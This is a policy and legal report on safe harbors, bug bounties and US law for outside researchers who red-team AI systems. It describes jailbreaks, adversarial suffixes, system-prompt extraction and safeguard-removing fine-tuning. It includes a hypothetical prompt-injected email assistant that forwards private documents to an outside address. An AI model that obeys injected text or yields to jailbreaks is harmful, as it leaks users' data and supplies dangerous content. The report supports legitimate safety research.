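# Legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems: safe harbors, bug bounties and the fear of reprisal

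## Outside testing of AI systems and what a safe harbor protects

Outside testers of AI systems look for faults in a company's AI products, and the company neither employs nor directs them. They include academics, security specialists, auditors, journalists, artists and ordinary users. Most use the same accounts as any other customer, under terms of service that forbid much of what they try. A company that objects to a test can close the tester's account and can sometimes sue. A safe harbor is a promise not to punish researchers for such testing when they act in good faith. A company can make the promise itself, or a legislature can write it into law.

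### Who tests from outside, and what developers miss

Developers invite some outside testers, such as selected experts who try a model before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) deals with evaluators whom a developer admits under a negotiated agreement on access, security and independence. Other testers work without asking permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which accompanied an open letter to AI companies, describes an artist who documented a "visual plagiarism problem" in the image generator Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation.

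A developer with its own safety team still needs outside researchers, partly because they are numerous and varied. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to thousands of people willing to test these systems, far more than companies employ or contract for the task, and to their variety, since developers often come from different groups and places than the people whom AI failures harm most. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a study of the channels for reporting AI flaws, observe that developers cannot find every critical flaw, especially when customers use a system in settings that nobody considered during development. A company that finds a fault in its own product also has commercial reasons to say little about it. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), criticizes developers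 for advertising the safety of their systems on the basis of internal tests that no outsider can reproduce.

Outsiders have found flaws in AI systems. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues list attacks that exploit languages with little training data, attacks that work by persuasion, and ways of retraining a model through the company's own interface that remove its safeguards undetected. The list is good evidence that flaws survive in-house testing, but weaker evidence that in-house teams didn't know about them, since a company may release a product despite a known weakness. Either way, the public may well hear of the flaw first from someone outside the company. More outside testing doesn't make a system safe, however. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which argues for large public testing programs, concedes that the practice still lacks a coherent theory, and a tester's failure to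 find flaws is only weak evidence that there are none.

### The vocabulary of testing

A flaw is any behavior of an AI system that can cause harm. A security vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone reach data or functions they have no permission to use. If a chatbot shows one customer another customer's messages, it has a security vulnerability, which is also a flaw. If it recommends lower salaries to women, it has a flaw but no vulnerability, because nobody has gained access to anything. Usage in the field is looser. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues tie a flaw to the violation of an explicit or implicit policy. They first define a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, then give the same definition for "hazard", the word safety engineers use where security professionals say "vulnerability".

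Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws. The term comes from security work, where a red team was a group authorized to imitate an attacker. AI researchers, as Longpre and colleagues note in the safe harbor paper, use it for tests of released systems, with or without the company's consent. Much of the legal trouble comes from this change in meaning. In a penetration test, the tester still attacks a system under a contract with its owner and within an agreed scope.

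Two techniques are very common in AI red teaming. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows that text as an instruction.

### How software companies came to accept reports

Twenty-five years ago a researcher who found a security hole in a commercial product had reason to fear legal action from its maker. *Research Threats*, an archive kept by the disclosure advocates at disclose.io, records the better-known cases. In 2001 the recording industry threatened the computer scientist Ed Felten over research that defeated four schemes for watermarking music. It relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, whose Section 1201 forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Felten's research appeared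 at a conference later that year. Hewlett-Packard invoked the same act in 2002 over a security hole in its Tru64 Unix operating system. In 2005 Mike Lynn resigned from his employer to give a talk on weaknesses in Cisco's routers, and then had to accept an injunction against further disclosure. In 2008 three researchers who had studied the fare cards of Boston's transit authority came under a gag order. The order was short-lived, and the authority later hired them as consultants.

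An argument about publication accompanied the threats. Advocates of full disclosure said companies would fix nothing until they were publicly embarrassed. The companies replied that publication helped attackers target customers who had no patch yet. The resulting compromise, which Albert describes in the August 2025 conference talk *Everything Old Is New Again*, was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Should Not Be A Crime* gives an example of the process working as intended. When the firm Pen Test Partners published its findings on the exercise company Peloton in May 2021, Peloton had already fixed the flaws that exposed its riders' private data.

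*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) argues for listening to outsiders because vendors, though they supply the fixes, "have no monopoly on the ability to discover vulnerabilities". The CERT Coordination Center, which produced the guide, has passed reports between finders and vendors since 1988, and it still meets companies that go through something like the stages of grief when they receive their first report.

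Over time, organizations began to publish vulnerability disclosure policies, which explain how to report a flaw and how the organization will treat the reporter. These policies may or may not offer payment. A bug bounty pays for reports of flaws within a published scope. By 2017, CyberScoop reported, the Defense Department and the General Services Administration (which manages property and purchasing for the United States government) had both launched bounties. That July, the Department of Justice noted in *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017) that a growing number of public and private organizations were adopting disclosure programs. Paying hackers had once been a radical idea, but the Saltzman Institute, introducing Ellis and Stevens's history of the market, *Bounty Everything* (2022), named Google and Starbucks among hundreds of organizations that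 did so.

The protection in such a policy is often a single sentence. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* for its own websites, the Department of Justice promises to consider research that complies with the policy "authorized". The word matters because the main United States law against computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is about access without authorization. In 2022 the department also adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, including research on systems the department doesn't own.

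Researchers still face legal threats. *Research Threats* listed 75 confirmed incidents by July 2026. In one, which it dates to January 2024, a German court fined a programmer 3,000 euros after he reported a security flaw that exposed customer data. In the latest, from May 2026, Microsoft responded to a researcher who had published details of unpatched Windows vulnerabilities with a statement that mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with law enforcement. Microsoft later said that it did not intend to pursue legal action solely for legitimate security research. The archive can't show how common threats are, because advocates compile it, it includes only incidents that came to light, and nobody keeps a matching list of the reports that vendors received politely. Albert worries that some bounty programs now accept reports only from researchers who agree to confidentiality,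 sometimes permanently. This removes the public disclosure that is supposed to follow the private report in coordinated disclosure.

### Why AI fits this model badly

In software security, the usual arrangement is that a researcher gets past a barrier and tells the owner, who fixes it. Many AI flaws involve no such barrier, and someone can discover that a model writes hate speech by asking it an ordinary question. When Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven developers' policies in early 2024, they found that existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security issues such as unauthorized account access, with OpenAI and Cohere as partial exceptions. The leading companies' terms also prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards, which researchers ordinarily use to study harmful outputs. A year later, Stanford HAI wrote that security researchers could rely on voluntary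 safe harbors, settled norms and the Justice Department's policy, while AI safety researchers still had nothing comparable.

Worse, a test can look just like misuse. To learn whether a model will explain how to make a poison, a researcher has to ask it, perhaps in the same words a poisoner would use, and the company's staff would then see the same text in their logs. Researchers usually can't avoid this by running the model themselves. Anyone can study a search engine without an account, but the prominent AI models require one, so the company controls who can study them. Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are an exception. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues think this helps to explain why so much red teaming concentrated on Meta's Llama, because nobody can suspend a copy that runs on the researcher's own machine. They also knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic,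 Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge how many of those suspensions were mistakes.

Repair is also different for AI systems. Coordinated disclosure depends on a vendor who can fix the problem, but the CERT Coordination Center has already handled a case without one. It issued a notice that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, is vulnerable to inputs that an attacker has crafted to fool it. The finder of such a flaw has no clear party to notify, because the inventors of the method have deployed nothing and the companies that use it are too many to trace. Some jailbreaks raise a milder version of this problem, because they work on several companies' models and the finder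 must report to each company separately. A company that runs its model as an online service can change it quickly for most customers, which should make AI easier to repair than, say, household devices, but only when somebody knows what change to make.

Some companies have tried to extend bug bounties and safe harbors beyond traditional software research. Facebook and Twitter ran pilots that offered bounties for finding social harms from their systems. HackerOne, which manages bounty programs for other organizations, introduced a standard safe harbor for software research in 2022 and added a separate one for AI in January 2026. It did so because AI testing often does not fit traditional disclosure frameworks, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). HackerOne has a commercial interest in saying this, though the academics reached a similar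 conclusion. The new safe harbor also covers research on safety and on "unexpected" behaviors of AI systems, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) reported.

### Two promises

A legal safe harbor is a commitment not to bring or support legal action over good-faith research. A technical safe harbor is a commitment not to suspend or restrict accounts because of that research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask companies for both. With only the legal commitment, a researcher could still lose the account she needs for her study and perhaps for the rest of her work. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, members of the same group add that a company can obstruct a study by rate limiting, or capping the number of requests an account may send. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise calls for protection against both lawsuits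 and loss of access.

Both promises depend on the researcher acting in good faith. The usual starting point is the Justice Department's 2022 definition, under which the researcher gains access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, takes care to avoid harming anyone, and uses the results mainly to promote security. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues widen this from security flaws to any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy normally disallows. *Frontier AI Auditing* would withhold protection from anyone who misuses sensitive information or breaks another law in the process. A company can waive only its own legal claims, so its promise does not stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

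The two promises are meant to prevent a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful and useful work because they fear punishment, more than to prevent the occasional lawsuit. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues describe researchers who pick safer topics than they would like, or show a sensitive finding only to a few friends. They gathered these accounts in informal conversations and acknowledge that the sample is skewed, since it leaves out everyone whom fear had already deterred. The size of the effect is harder to establish. Invited testers may feel it too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends considering a legal safe harbor even inside a negotiated agreement, because an evaluator who sees a legal risk has an incentive to narrow the tests or soften the conclusions.

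### Three hypothetical tests

How much protection a tester needs, and from whom, depends heavily on the test. Three invented cases show the most important differences.

In Test A, a researcher tests an AI email assistant with two accounts of her own. She connects the assistant to one account and uses the other to send that account a message containing a prompt injection. The assistant reads the message and forwards private documents to an address she controls, so only her own data leaks.

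Test B is an audit for discrimination. An auditor writes a script that sends a chatbot 5,000 prompts, many of them identical except for a name or another sign of a person's sex or ethnic origin. The auditor then compares the answers.

Test C is a jailbreak. A researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot provide dangerous technical information it would normally refuse to give, such as how to produce a toxic agent. She now has both the jailbreak and the chatbot's answer, and other people might misuse either one.

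## Working out which United States laws a test might break

A researcher who tests an AI system in the United States has five kinds of law to consider: the CFAA, Section 1201, contract law, trade secret law and state computer-crime laws. Congress passed the first two for other purposes, the CFAA in 1986 to deal with computer break-ins and Section 1201 in 1998 to deal with digital piracy. One test can fall under several of these laws at once, and a researcher who defeats a claim under one may still lose under another.

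| Law | What it forbids | Who can enforce it | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Obtaining information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access; damaging a computer | Federal prosecutors; people and companies that suffer certain kinds of loss | Up to one year in prison for a basic first offense, or five if the motive was gain or the access furthered another crime or tort; compensation and court orders in civil suits |
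| Section 1201 | Bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work; supplying tools for doing so | Anyone whom the violation injures; federal prosecutors, if the act was willful and for financial gain | Proven losses, or $200 to $2,500 for each act; up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offense |
| Contract law | Breaking terms that the tester accepted | The company | Compensation for proven loss; sometimes an order to stop |
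| Trade secret law | Acquiring, using or disclosing a secret by improper means | The owner of the secret; prosecutors, in cases of deliberate theft | Compensation, plus up to twice as much again for willful and malicious conduct; court orders |
| State computer-crime laws | Varies; often access to a computer, or use of its data, without permission | State prosecutors; in some states, the owner of the computer | Varies |

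### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The part of the CFAA that matters most to testers makes it an offense to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information. This provision covers practically every computer connected to the internet, and reading text on a screen counts as obtaining it. Whether a test breaks this provision therefore depends almost entirely on authorization. The act doesn't define "without authorization", but it defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter". For years the federal courts disagreed about whether people committed this offense if they had permission to use a system but used it for a purpose its owner had banned. If they did, any company could create new crimes by rewriting its terms of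 service.

The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database. His department allowed officers to use the database only for police work, but his login was valid and he could ordinarily call up the record. Six of the nine justices held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because a person does so only by obtaining information from areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to that person. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" because a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a given area inside it. A person who is allowed into an area does not violate this part of the act by obtaining information there for an improper purpose.

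The Court did not decide what puts an area off limits. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers count, such as a password, or whether a contract or policy can also restrict access. The question made no difference to Van Buren's case, but it matters a good deal to AI testers because most rules against testing are contractual. A ban on using a chatbot to generate malware resembles the police department's rule about purposes, and *Van Buren* suggests that breaking it is not a crime. A clause that forbids some people to enter the service at all looks more like a limit on access. Companies can word the same prohibition either way, which is a reason not to make criminal liability depend on the wording.

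The case closest to an AI audit is *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). Two computer scientists at Northeastern University wanted to test recruiting websites for discrimination by setting up fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. Fearing prosecution, they sued the government before doing the research. A federal judge in Washington concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the researchers' plan would not violate that law. The ruling is encouraging, but it predates *Van Buren* and, as a trial court decision, does not bind other judges.

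In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn demanded that the data company hiQ Labs stop using automated tools to copy public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reconsidered the dispute after *Van Buren* and sided with hiQ again in April 2022. The court reasoned that a website open to everyone has no barrier to entry, so the idea of access without authorization probably doesn't apply. The ruling was preliminary, and it is of limited help to AI researchers because the prominent AI services usually require an account for at least some of their models.

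In an earlier decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit agreed that breaking a website's terms is not enough for liability under the CFAA. But Facebook had also sent Power Ventures a letter telling it to stay out and had blocked its IP addresses, and Power Ventures carried on by switching to new ones. The court held that Power Ventures was acting without authorization from the moment it received the letter. A researcher who opens a second account after a suspension is in a similar position, especially if the company has also told her in writing to stay out.

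Private companies can also sue under the CFAA, but in most cases they must first show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss covers the reasonable cost of responding to the offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, along with revenue lost through an interruption of service. In *Van Buren* the Court remarked that these definitions concern technological harms, such as corrupted files. Answering a few thousand short prompts costs an AI company very little, but a week of investigation by its security staff could easily cost more than $5,000. The threshold is therefore weak protection against a company determined to sue, though the company must also prove that the researcher violated the Act.

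Test A, the prompt injection between the researcher's own accounts, carries little risk under the CFAA. The assistant sends her only her own documents, so she obtains nothing she isn't entitled to. That would change if she sent the same message to a stranger, or if the assistant replied with another customer's files. She would then have reached data behind somebody else's login, which she is not authorized to access on any reading of *Van Buren*.

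In Test B, the discrimination audit, the chatbot answers anyone with an account, and the auditor's script submits questions that any customer could type. If the terms forbid automated use, the auditor has broken a rule about how to use the service, but *Van Buren* and *Sandvig* both suggest that this is not an offense. The two cases offer much less reassurance if the company tells the auditor to stop and the auditor keeps running the script from a new account.

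Test C is harder. The researcher has a valid account, and her jailbreak is only text typed into the company's input box. But the company has trained the model to refuse her request, and its lawyers could call that refusal a closed technical gate. The better reading is probably that the statute concerns information in places that a user may not enter. The model generates each answer afresh, using the same weights for every customer, and the jailbreak opens no file or folder. This defense is much weaker if the jailbreak extracts something that the company has stored and tried to hide, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives the model before each conversation).

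### The Justice Department's charging policy

The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers reduces the criminal risk if the evidence shows that the defendant did such research and intended to. The researcher must access the system solely to work on a security flaw, use a method designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or services, or of their users. Someone who looks for security holes to extort money from the owner does not qualify, even if they call it research.

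Test A clearly meets this definition. Test B probably doesn't, because biased answers are not a security vulnerability in the usual sense. The definition mentions safety only in the requirement about how the researcher uses the results, so a bias audit might well make a service safer for its users and still fail the first requirement, which covers only security flaws. Test C is somewhere in between, because people in the industry often treat a jailbreak as a security matter even when it produces only harmful text.

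A lesser-known part of the same policy is more useful to the auditor. It tells prosecutors not to charge people with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking the terms of a service that is open to the public. The department gave the example of fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is almost exactly what the *Sandvig* researchers had planned. This protection does not depend on whether the flaw concerns security. But it weakens once the company has clearly withdrawn permission in writing, because the department regards the person as unauthorized from that point on.

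The policy is an internal instruction to federal prosecutors. A defendant can't enforce it in court, and the department can change it. Since federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, a later administration could in principle prosecute a test that the current one would not. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing, because Congress gave injured parties their own right to sue, which the department can't waive. It doesn't bind state prosecutors either, who enforce their own states' laws.

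### Section 1201 and the AI exemption refused in 2024

Section 1201 forbids anyone to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. To circumvent a measure is to decrypt, avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair it without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if users ordinarily have to supply information or apply a process, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. The encryption on a film disc is the standard example. The software behind a chatbot may also be a copyrighted work, so researchers began to worry that getting past a chatbot's safeguards would count as circumvention.

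Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular classes of works from the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not harm people's ability to make noninfringing uses of the works. Good-faith security research already has such an exemption. The exemptions cover only the act of circumvention, as the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains, and a separate ban on supplying circumvention tools stays in force.

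In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI models, and the Register's recommendation, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), summarizes the responses. HackerOne, OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council (a group that lobbies for legal protection of security research) asked the Office to extend the request to other harmful outputs. A group of academics, including several who had written the safe harbor paper, supported them. The academics said that the existing exemption might not cover research on discrimination or similar harms, and that account requirements, rate limits and safeguards in the models hindered researchers. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner each wrote to stress the value of research on the trustworthiness and safety of AI.

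The opponents were an association of app developers, the bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of creators and copyright owners. They called the proposal far too broad. The disc licensors pointed out that manufacturers now put AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for any device that runs AI might also unlock films. The opponents also complained that the researchers had not identified a specific lock or explained how they would break it. They thought the obstacle to the research was the terms of service, which a copyright rulemaking could not change. Some added that the Office should not act while Congress and the regulators were still working out AI policy.

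The Register, Shira Perlmutter, rejected the fear about disc players by narrowing the request to generative AI systems that companies run as online services. She also thought the research was probably noninfringing. But she agreed with the opponents about the cause of the problem and recommended against the exemption. A company that disapproves of a test can close the tester's account whether or not Section 1201 exists, and the researchers' techniques did not appear to be circumvention. The supporters had offered no concrete example of research abandoned because of Section 1201. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the Office's general counsel, Suzanne Wilson, said at the announcement that the refusal was not a judgment on the research and that Congress or other agencies might want to act.

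The reasoning is more valuable to researchers than the exemption might have been, because the Register went through the techniques one by one.

**New accounts.** A login system is a classic access control, and a researcher who hacked it would risk violating Section 1201. The researchers instead proposed to use valid credentials, opening another account after a ban or borrowing a colleague's if necessary. Most federal trial courts that have considered the matter hold that using a valid password is not circumvention, even if the user has no right to use it. The Register agreed, but added in a footnote that she was not approving the conduct. She also did not rule on the CFAA, under which returning after a ban may be the riskiest thing a tester can do, as *Power Ventures* shows.

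A rate limit requires users to refrain from sending requests too fast. It doesn't require them to apply any information or process to gain access to a work, so in the Register's view it isn't an access control under Section 1201. A script that waits longer after each error message is designed to stay within the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explained how to write one. The Register also doubted that rotating internet addresses would violate Section 1201. At least one court had dismissed a Section 1201 claim over a website that blocked traffic from certain providers, because users could still reach the site through others.

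**Jailbreak prompts.** Companies restrain their models with input and output filters, hidden instructions, and further training. None of these requires a user to supply anything like a key, and an almost endless variety of prompts will pass through them. The line between what they block and what they allow is also blurred. In one study in the record, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when no one tried to trick them. The system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt, so the Register saw no sign that jailbreaking disables or bypasses anything. She thought the closest thing to traditional circumvention was the adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly random characters that makes a model comply when added to a forbidden request, but she doubted that even this would qualify.

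Customers can fine-tune some models by training them further on their own data, which can weaken the safety training. Researchers have shown that this can happen by accident, even with harmless data. Courts are unlikely to treat safety training as an effective lock under Section 1201 if customers can break it without noticing.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a part of the Commerce Department that the Register must consult, partly disagreed in its letter, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024). According to the U.S. Copyright Office, NTIA agreed about new accounts and rate limits. But it thought that a jailbreak that makes a model reveal its system prompt would be circumvention, because the developer had trained the model not to disclose it. NTIA therefore supported an exemption. Failing that, it wanted the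 Register to interpret the existing security research exemption to cover at least some AI work, arguing that biased or discriminatory output might itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability".

The Register declined. Nobody had petitioned to widen the security exemption, which applies only to devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired or to systems whose operator has given permission. Most outside tests of a chatbot meet neither condition, since the chatbot runs on the company's servers and the company hasn't agreed. The researchers' proposed wording had the same requirement, which would have made their exemption useless against an unwilling company. NTIA wanted to drop that requirement, but the Register had "significant reservations", partly because running a large model costs money and the company would be paying for tests it had not allowed.

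The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasons for the refusal "actually good news", because the Office had clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate Section 1201. This is broadly right, though "clarified" is a little strong, since the Register had a thin record and wrote throughout about what "appears" or is "unlikely". She was advising the Librarian, and a court hearing a company's claim would reach its own conclusion, possibly with better evidence about how the safeguards work. A plaintiff could also quote the Hacking Policy Council, which was on the researchers' side but had described these techniques in its filings as ways of circumventing technological measures.

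Under the Register's reasoning, Tests A, B and C all fall outside Section 1201. In Test A, the injected message may slip past a filter, but the assistant reads it as it would any other email. The auditor in Test B only changes the names in a list of questions, which bypasses nothing. Test C is an ordinary jailbreak, and it doesn't fit the case that worried NTIA either, because it produces dangerous technical information rather than the system prompt. If a jailbreak prompt is not circumvention, publishing one should not count as supplying a circumvention tool. This reasoning does not cover a researcher who breaks into the company's servers to copy the model's weights.

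### What 5,000 prompts could cost

Much of the fear of Section 1201 comes from its damages provision. Instead of proving a loss, a plaintiff can ask for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of the 5,000 prompts in Test B counted as one act, the auditor would owe between $1 million (5,000 × $200) and $12.5 million (5,000 × $2,500).

This reading is doubtful. The prompts in Test B are ordinary questions that the chatbot is there to answer, so it is hard to see what each one circumvents. A company might have a stronger claim that the auditor circumvented a rate limit by rotating internet addresses. But the statute sets damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention, and someone who gets around a barrier once and then asks 5,000 questions has arguably committed one act. The company would also have to identify the copyrighted work that the auditor reached.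 The Register found this unclear even for the model itself, because other programs stand between the model and the user, and because nobody has settled whether copyright protects a model. A judge can also reduce or cancel the award if the defendant shows that she did not know, and had no reason to believe, that she was breaking the law. An auditor who had read the Register's recommendation would have a good argument on that point.

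The $12.5 million figure is therefore a poor estimate of what an auditor would pay. A lawyer can still cite it in a threatening letter, and a researcher without her own lawyer may not know how unreliable it is.

### The 2027 round

The next round of Section 1201 exemptions is under way. In April 2026, GitHub, the code-sharing platform, was asking developers which Section 1201 issues to press, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). Petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24. The U.S. Copyright Office published a notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28, 2026, according to its page *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. In the notice, the Register said she would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will go through the full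 procedure again. Good-faith security research is on the Office's list of *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, so its exemption should continue until October 2030 if the Librarian follows the recommendation.

The Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its overview names only Class 8, on the repair of computer programs. Van der Sar's *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* reports that another class covers replacement copies of films and similar works. Neither concerns AI research, and anyone hoping to rely on one of the other eight can check its scope in the notice of October 28. Supporters must file arguments and evidence by December 7, 2026, opponents by February 22, 2027, and anyone replying by March 22.

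Any future request for an AI exemption will face the objections that defeated the last one. Its supporters would need to name a technical measure, identify the copyrighted work it protects, and find a researcher who gave up a project because of Section 1201 rather than a likely ban. Extracting system prompts is the most promising candidate, since one federal agency already believes that the law forbids it. However, the Register warned in 2024 that an exemption for conduct that is probably lawful could suggest that similar conduct outside the exemption is not.

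### Contract, trade secrets and state law

A tester is more likely to break a contract than any of these statutes. Test C violates the terms of most leading AI services, and Test B violates any terms that forbid automated use. Test A may also violate a company's terms, depending on how broadly they ban attempts to interfere with its product. Only the company can sue for breach of contract, and it normally has to prove what the breach cost. A single jailbreak may cost it a few cents of computing time, which is presumably one reason companies prefer to close accounts.

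Contract claims can still be costly. hiQ's victories over LinkedIn concerned the CFAA, but in November 2022 the trial court ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and using fake accounts. The next month hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. Under *Van Buren* and *Sandvig*, breaking such an agreement is unlikely to be a federal crime by itself, but neither case makes the breach lawful.

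Trade secret law becomes relevant when a test uncovers confidential information, such as the company's system prompt or details of how it trained the model. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the company must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret and that the tester acquired it by improper means, or disclosed it knowing that someone had. Improper means include misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering. The company could argue that its terms prohibit reverse engineering, although a promise not to study a product is different from a promise to keep its secrets. It would also have to explain how the information was kept secret if its chatbot will repeat it to a member of the public. None of the three tests needs confidential information. Researchers usually run into this law by finding such information by accident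 and publishing it in full.

Every state also has a computer-crime law, and some are broader than the CFAA. California's matters most because so many AI companies are based there. Section 502 of its penal code punishes anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system and, without permission, takes, copies or uses data from it. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that the access need not be unauthorized, so a person with a valid login can violate the law by what she does with the data afterward. The Supreme Court later rejected a similar theory for the CFAA in *Van Buren*. The system's owner can sue under Section 502 without showing $5,000 in losses. For the auditor in Test B, who logs in properly and then copies 5,000 answers into a spreadsheet against the company's terms, the California statute may be a more realistic worry than the federal one.

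## Reading the terms of service and the account rules

Whether the auditor in Test B breaks the company's terms depends partly on how she reaches the model. AI companies usually have one agreement for their chat apps and another for the API, the interface through which a customer's own software sends prompts to the model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, apply to ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals, and forbid customers to "automatically or programmatically" extract data or output. OpenAI's agreement for business and API customers, in a copy from June 2025, forbids only extraction "other than as permitted through the Services". APIs are designed to take prompts from scripts, so using a script to send the auditor's 5,000 questions is probably a breach in ChatGPT and ordinary use through the API. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly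 ban bots and scripts, except for access through an API key.

A company may give its chat app instructions and filters that the API lacks, in which case an audit through the API tests the model rather than the product most people use. To test the product itself, a researcher needs either the company's permission or enough time to do it by hand.

### Finding the whole agreement

The terms a customer accepts are rarely the whole contract. OpenAI's terms incorporate its Service Terms and require users to follow its Usage Policies, its Sharing & Publication Policy and any other guidelines it issues. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated November 13, prevail over the main agreement where the two conflict, so a paragraph about one product can override a general rule. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have a separate version of the Terms of Use.

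Some rules apply to testers who have no account with the company that set the rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) covers the end users of products that other firms build on its Claude models. If the email assistant in Test A runs on Claude, Anthropic expects the researcher to follow that policy, and the assistant's maker will have its own terms.

Terms can also change during a study. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the current policy on October 8, five weeks before it took effect on November 12, so a study that ran through the autumn came under two versions. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, found that Anthropic's consumer terms of October 8, 2025 were still in place on October 21, 2026. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes that materially hurt users, but its other changes take effect as soon as it posts them. A researcher should save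 a dated copy of every document on the day testing starts and check for changes before each new round.

### The clauses that catch research

| | OpenAI (terms of January 1, 2026) | Anthropic (consumer terms of October 8, 2025; usage policy of November 12, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | No bypassing of "protective measures or safety mitigations" | No jailbreaking or prompt injection "without prior authorization" |
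| Reverse engineering | No attempts to discover "underlying components", including models, unless the law protects them | No reverse engineering, unless the law protects it |
| Automated queries | No automatic extraction of data or output | No bots or scripts without an API key or explicit permission |
| Accounts | No sharing of logins; no general ban on a second account | No sharing of logins; no extra accounts to avoid detection or get around safeguards; no return through another account after a ban |
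| Content | No "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity", with details in separate policies | A long list of prohibited uses, including weapons, malware, hateful behavior and sexual content |
| Exception for research | None in these terms | Jailbreaks with prior authorization; security research on computer systems that the user owns or has permission to test |

Test C breaks the safeguards rule at both companies unless the researcher has permission. With OpenAI, she has to look for an exception outside the Terms of Use, such as a safe harbor. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows jailbreaking with prior authorization but gives no procedure for requesting it. Test A raises the same problem at Anthropic, because the policy names prompt injection alongside jailbreaking. The researcher's two email accounts don't break the rule on multiple accounts, which concerns accounts with Anthropic.

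Anthropic's exception for security research is in the part of the policy on breaking into computers and networks. It lets people use Claude to look for holes in systems they own or have permission to test, but it doesn't let them attack Claude itself. Anthropic also runs verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards. These programs help people whose legitimate work keeps setting off the filters. They are less useful for Test C, because an account with looser safeguards is poorly suited to testing whether the normal ones work.

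The content rules are less of an obstacle to Test B. Anthropic forbids users to engage in or promote discrimination, and an auditor who measures it does neither. The new policy also prohibits "sustained and needless" cruelty toward Anthropic's models, which might worry researchers who send a chatbot large numbers of hostile prompts. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reports that model testing is still allowed, though Anthropic has not published a comprehensive definition of abuse.

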